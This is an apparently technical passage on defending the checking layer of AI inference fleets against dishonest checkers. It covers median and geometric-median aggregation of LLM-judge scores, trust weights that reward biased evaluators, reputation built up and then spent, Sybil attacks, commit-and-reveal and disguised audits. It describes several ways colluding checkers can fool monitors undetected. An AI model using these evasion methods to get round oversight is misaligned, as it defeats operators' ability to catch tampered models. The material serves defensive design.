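The *breakdown point* of such a rule is the smallest share of reports that someone must change to push the result arbitrarily far. With eleven checkers, it is 1/11 for the mean, 3/11 for a trimmed mean that discards two scores at each end, and 6/11 for the median. The median's breakdown point approaches one half as the panel grows. A high breakdown point limits how far dishonest checkers can move the result, but a small shift can still change the verdict on a replica close to the threshold. If the operator removes replicas that score below 7.2, the liars in the example can determine whether this replica is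 removed.

How far dishonest checkers can move the median depends on how much the honest checkers disagree. Suppose the eight honest scores are instead 4.0, 5.0, 6.0, 7.0, 7.6, 8.6, 9.4 and 10. The honest median is still 7.3, but three liars can now move the overall median anywhere from 6.0 to 8.6. They can still move it only as far as the third or sixth honest score, but those scores are now further apart.

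In a large panel with the same share of liars and normally distributed honest scores, liars can shift the combined verdict by at most about half the standard deviation of the honest scores. Adding checkers in the same proportions doesn't reduce this maximum, but making each honest checker more precise does. For example, if honest checkers disagree because of rounding noise, scoring more tokens per replica reduces it.

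The median protects against dishonest checkers, but if all checkers are honest and their errors are independent and normally distributed, a large panel needs about 57% more checkers for the median to be as precise as the mean.

### False scores in a panel of language models

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) measured the trade-off on panels of three language-model judges drawn from a pool of 13. The judges scored answers from three public datasets on up to five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The team replaced up to half of the judges' scores with false ones and compared each panel's result with reference scores.

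Their preferred rule is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. It can catch abnormal combinations of scores even when each score looks normal by itself. Suppose the correct scores for two qualities are 2.5 and 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a faulty judge gives 0 and 5. Each score is possible by itself, but the pair is far from the correct one.

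The most extreme result came from false scores far outside the scale. On one dataset with a scale of 0 to 4, replacing 40% of the scores produced a typical error (root-mean-square error) of about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, so both combined scores were useless. When 40% of scores are false, two or more of the three judges have false scores 35% of the time, and no median of three can correct for that. Rejecting scores outside the scale would have prevented errors of this size under either rule.

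The results for false scores within the scale are more informative. When the team replaced 30% of scores with random combinations of the lowest and highest values, one panel's error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. For some other kinds of false score, the two rules differed by 0.3 or less on the largest panel. With no false scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. When the added errors were random but unbiased, the mean was slightly better.

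The team corrupted each score independently, so the experiment doesn't show how the rules perform against dishonest checkers that coordinate. In a panel of three, two dishonest checkers that report identical scores set the geometric median to those scores, whatever the third reports.

Honest judges sometimes produce similarly misleading scores. On one dataset, the software could not read the smallest judge's output in 33% of cases and recorded a zero each time. An aggregator should treat unreadable output as missing, because a zero looks like strong evidence that the answer was bad.

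### A trust rule that rewards moderate bias

*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which some independently owned computers answer requests and others score the answers to decide what each answer earns. The simulation had five evaluators, small models that compare an answer with a reference text and score it from 0 to 10. Three randomly chosen evaluators scored each job, and each setting ran for 5,000 jobs.

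Even without an attack, the median of the five evaluators' scores tracked a separate measure of quality better than the mean did, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.58. One honest evaluator tended to give better answers lower scores, and this affected the median less than the mean. But the best single evaluator also reached 0.75, so an operator who knew which one to trust would have gained nothing from using all five.

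In the team's tabulated attack results, four of the five evaluators are dishonest, so any sample of three contains at least two liars, who control the median. When the liars lowered their scores, the average payment for an answer fell by 57% under the median and 52% under the mean. When they raised them, it rose by 45% and 39%. Beyond its breakdown point, the median does more harm than the mean because it can ignore the one honest score, which the mean still counts. Random or occasional changes to the scores altered payments by less than 1% under the median and by 1% to 2% under the mean. The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median because discarding the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one.

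Sampling also makes the median more vulnerable to a minority of liars. Two liars among five evaluators can never control the median of all five, but a random sample of three includes both of them 30% of the time, and they then control the sample's median.

Tian and colleagues also tried weights that depend on each evaluator's record. After every job, the system updates an evaluator's weight $w$ by

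$$w \leftarrow w\,\bigl(1 + \lambda(0.5 - d)\bigr),$$

within a fixed minimum and maximum. Here $d$ is the distance between the evaluator's score and the combined score, as a fraction of the ten-point scale, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of learning.

This rule increases the weight of any evaluator that is less than five points away from the combined score. Suppose two honest evaluators each give a poor answer 2 points and a liar gives it 9. With equal weights, the combined score is 4.3, which is 4.7 points from the liar's score, so the liar's weight goes up slightly. A liar that adds only three points to each score gains weight faster. It shifts the combined score by one point and is two points away from it, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ its weight grows by 3% per job, compared with 4% for the honest evaluators. All three eventually reach the maximum weight, and from then on the liar counts as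 much as each honest evaluator.

The simulation fits this account. With no attack, each evaluator's average distance from the combined score was between 9% and 21% of the scale, even for the evaluator that tended to give better answers lower scores. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that weights can drift up to the maximum. Under all four attacks, trust weights gave results within 0.1 percentage points of those from a plain mean.

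Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.1 would penalise a consistent bias of three points, but the rule would still measure agreement instead of accuracy. If two liars give a poor answer 9 points and one honest evaluator gives it 2, the combined score is 6.7 and the honest evaluator is furthest from it, at 4.7 points away. A stricter cut-off would reduce the honest evaluator's weight faster than the liars'. The team suggests occasional tasks with stronger supervision, which would measure evaluators against something other than one another.

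### Reputation built up and then spent

Measuring accuracy correctly doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can have a checker report honestly until a lie is valuable. In the earlier example of five weighted checkers, the reference comparison has far more weight than the graded questions or any of the three customers' complaints. Suppose a tampered replica fails the graded questions and all three customers complain. If the reference comparison also raises an alarm, the calculated chance that the replica is bad is 99%. If the comparison falsely passes the replica, the calculated chance is only 4%, and the aggregator takes no action.

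The same checker alone cannot easily get a good replica removed. If it raises an alarm and the other four checkers pass the replica, the calculated chance that the replica is bad is 0.9%. Bad replicas are so rare that the aggregator needs more evidence than this to remove a replica.

Weights may still be useful, since losing an accurate checker to an attacker reduces accuracy under any rule. *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain* (2019) considers five validators, two that are right 90% of the time and three that are right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a simple majority is right 88% of the time, and the best weights raise this to 93%. If one of the two accurate validators starts always voting for the wrong answer, accuracy falls to 60% with equal votes and 58% with weights. An operator can cap the weights to limit the damage if a trusted checker turns dishonest, but the cap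 lowers accuracy somewhat while everyone is honest.

### One attacker under many names

Every rule so far depends on the aggregator knowing how many separate checkers there are. In a *Sybil attack*, one participant poses as many. If a majority of customer reports decides whether a replica is healthy, an attacker with 21 accounts can outvote 20 honest customers. Giving each client one vote, as Panorama does, fails if one person can register as many clients. Reputation offers limited protection because false identities can earn it too, and an attacker can replace any that lose it.

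*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether participants without a central authority can stop one attacker from posing as many participants. They could require each newcomer to prove that it has its own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. If the tests take place at different times, even one ordinary computer can take them one after another under any number of names.

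Vouching has a similar weakness, because if a newcomer needs recommendations from $q$ existing members, $q$ dishonest members can admit any number of false identities. Douceur concludes that without a central authority these attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. Later work often accepted this conclusion. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certified identities or described the problem without solving it.

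An operator is in a better position than the networks Douceur studied, because it can act as the central authority for its own checkers and issue one credential to each. Customers are harder to count, because even if the operator gives one vote to each paying organisation instead of each account, a determined attacker can register several companies.

Bittensor is a network that pays independent computer operators for AI work. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), it compares validators' scores with a median weighted by *stake*, the tokens each validator has committed, and reduces outlying scores. Because influence depends on stake, a validator gains nothing by splitting its tokens among 100 identities. The design aims to resist collusion by validators with up to half of the stake, but an attacker who bought more than that could control the scores.

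### Defences and what gets past them

Each of these defences deals with a different weakness in the checking layer:

| Defence | Problem it answers | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission control | One attacker under many names | Verifying identities, and losing some outside reports | Stolen credentials |
| Random assignment | Liars that gather around one replica | Giving every checker access to every replica | A large dishonest share |
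| Sealed reports | Copying, and lies tailored to other reports | An extra round of messages | Liars that agree in advance |
| Disguised known-answer tests | Checkers that lie often | Test replicas and extra traffic | A lie about one chosen replica |
| Attested checkers | Altered checking software | Special hardware and a current list of approved versions | False input to genuine software |
| A small trusted audit | A vote that liars control | Careful tests of disputed replicas | An attacker inside the audit |

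Suppose seven of an operator's 70 checkers are dishonest, and seven checkers vote on each replica. If the attacker can influence the assignments, all seven dishonest checkers may examine the tampered replica. If the operator assigns checkers at random, four or more of the seven are dishonest only 0.12% of the time. The average miss rate is about 10%, because one or two dishonest checkers are often present and honest checkers also make mistakes. Drawing new checkers each round gives the operator another chance to catch the replica.

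The component that makes the draw must be honest, or at least open to inspection. VeriLLM uses a *verifiable random function*, which produces a number that others cannot predict but can check afterwards. Its computers both answer requests and verify one another's answers, which enlarges the pool of possible checkers. Wang and colleagues report that verification takes about 1% as much compute as inference. Karvonen and colleagues found that processing a finished answer was three to five times as fast as generating it, which implies 20% to 33%. An operator should therefore measure the compute needed on its own hardware before planning how often to check.

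**Sealed reports.** A checker can save work by copying another's report, which harms the vote even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose three of the seven checkers copy a fourth. Those four always agree, and it takes four alarms to flag a replica, so the copied checker's report always decides the verdict. The miss rate returns to 20%, and false alarms rise from two to about 500.

*A Blockchain-based Platform for Reliable Inference and Training of Large-Scale Models* (2023) prevents copying with a *commit-and-reveal* scheme. It works in two stages:

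1. Each checker computes a hash of its report, a secret random number and its own address, and publishes only the hash.
2. After all the hashes are in, each checker reveals its report and random number, and the others verify that they match the hash.

Without the random number, anyone could hash both "healthy" and "unhealthy" and see which one matches. The address stops a checker from submitting someone else's hash as its own. The scheme also prevents a liar from waiting for the honest scores and then choosing a lie just large enough to change the result. A checker can still refuse to reveal its report, so the aggregator needs a deadline and a rule for missing reports.

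Known-answer tests, which use planted faults, quickly expose a checker that always reports "healthy". An honest checker with a 20% miss rate misses five independent planted faults in a row only 0.03% of the time. The tests work only if they are disguised so that a dishonest checker cannot recognise them.

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, designed such tests for a service that decides which AI agents may contact one another. An auditor might register two agents that the rules forbid to communicate, then see whether the service lets them. To avoid recognition, auditors use the same software as ordinary users and no special credentials, and they vary the timing of their requests. If the service misbehaves on a share $\alpha$ of requests, a test reveals misbehaviour with probability $q$, and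 the auditor runs $m$ tests every $\delta$ units of time, the expected time to detection is

$$\frac{\delta}{1 - (1-\alpha q)^m}.$$

With four tests a day, $q = 1$ and misbehaviour on 1% of requests, detection takes about 25 days on average. Auditing reduced the service's throughput on the most common requests to about 85% of normal. Full Byzantine replication, in which several copies must agree on each operation, reduced it to about 1%.

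The formula works less well for checkers that make honest mistakes. The contact service should never break its own rules, so one violation proves there is a problem. But a health checker that normally misses 20% of faults could lie just often enough to raise its miss rate to 21%, and the operator would need about 6,400 planted faults for the difference to be twice the standard error. If it lies only about one real tampered replica, planted faults elsewhere will never reveal it. The tests are most useful for checks with exact answers, where honest checkers should never be wrong.

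**Attested checkers.** Prifti and colleagues suggest using attestation for validators and monitoring their verdicts for unusual patterns. Attestation can show that a checker runs the approved program, but that program will still give wrong reports if someone alters the test questions or the answers it receives. Attestation can't verify the judgement of customers or employees who act as checkers, so it protects only the automated part of the checking layer.

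**A small trusted audit.** The operator can keep one slow, well-protected test outside the vote and let it overrule the result. In a fleet of 10,000, testing 100 randomly chosen replicas a day would take 100 days on average to reach a particular one. Testing the disputed ones is much faster. Suppose three of seven checkers call every replica healthy, and the operator audits every replica with at least two alarms. The audit would cover about 140 good replicas and 97% of the bad ones, while the vote alone would remove 41% of the bad ones. If the dishonest checkers lie only about the bad replicas, the audit would cover about 440 good ones.

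Dishonest checkers can respond by overloading the audit with flagged replicas. If the same three checkers call every replica unhealthy, all 10,000 qualify for an audit. The operator should then audit a random sample first. Once the audit has found a few dozen good replicas, the operator can identify and suspend the three checkers that flagged all of them, since honest checkers flag only about 5%. Checkers that lie more selectively are harder to expose, but each audited replica adds to a record of every checker's accuracy that doesn't depend on the other checkers' reports.
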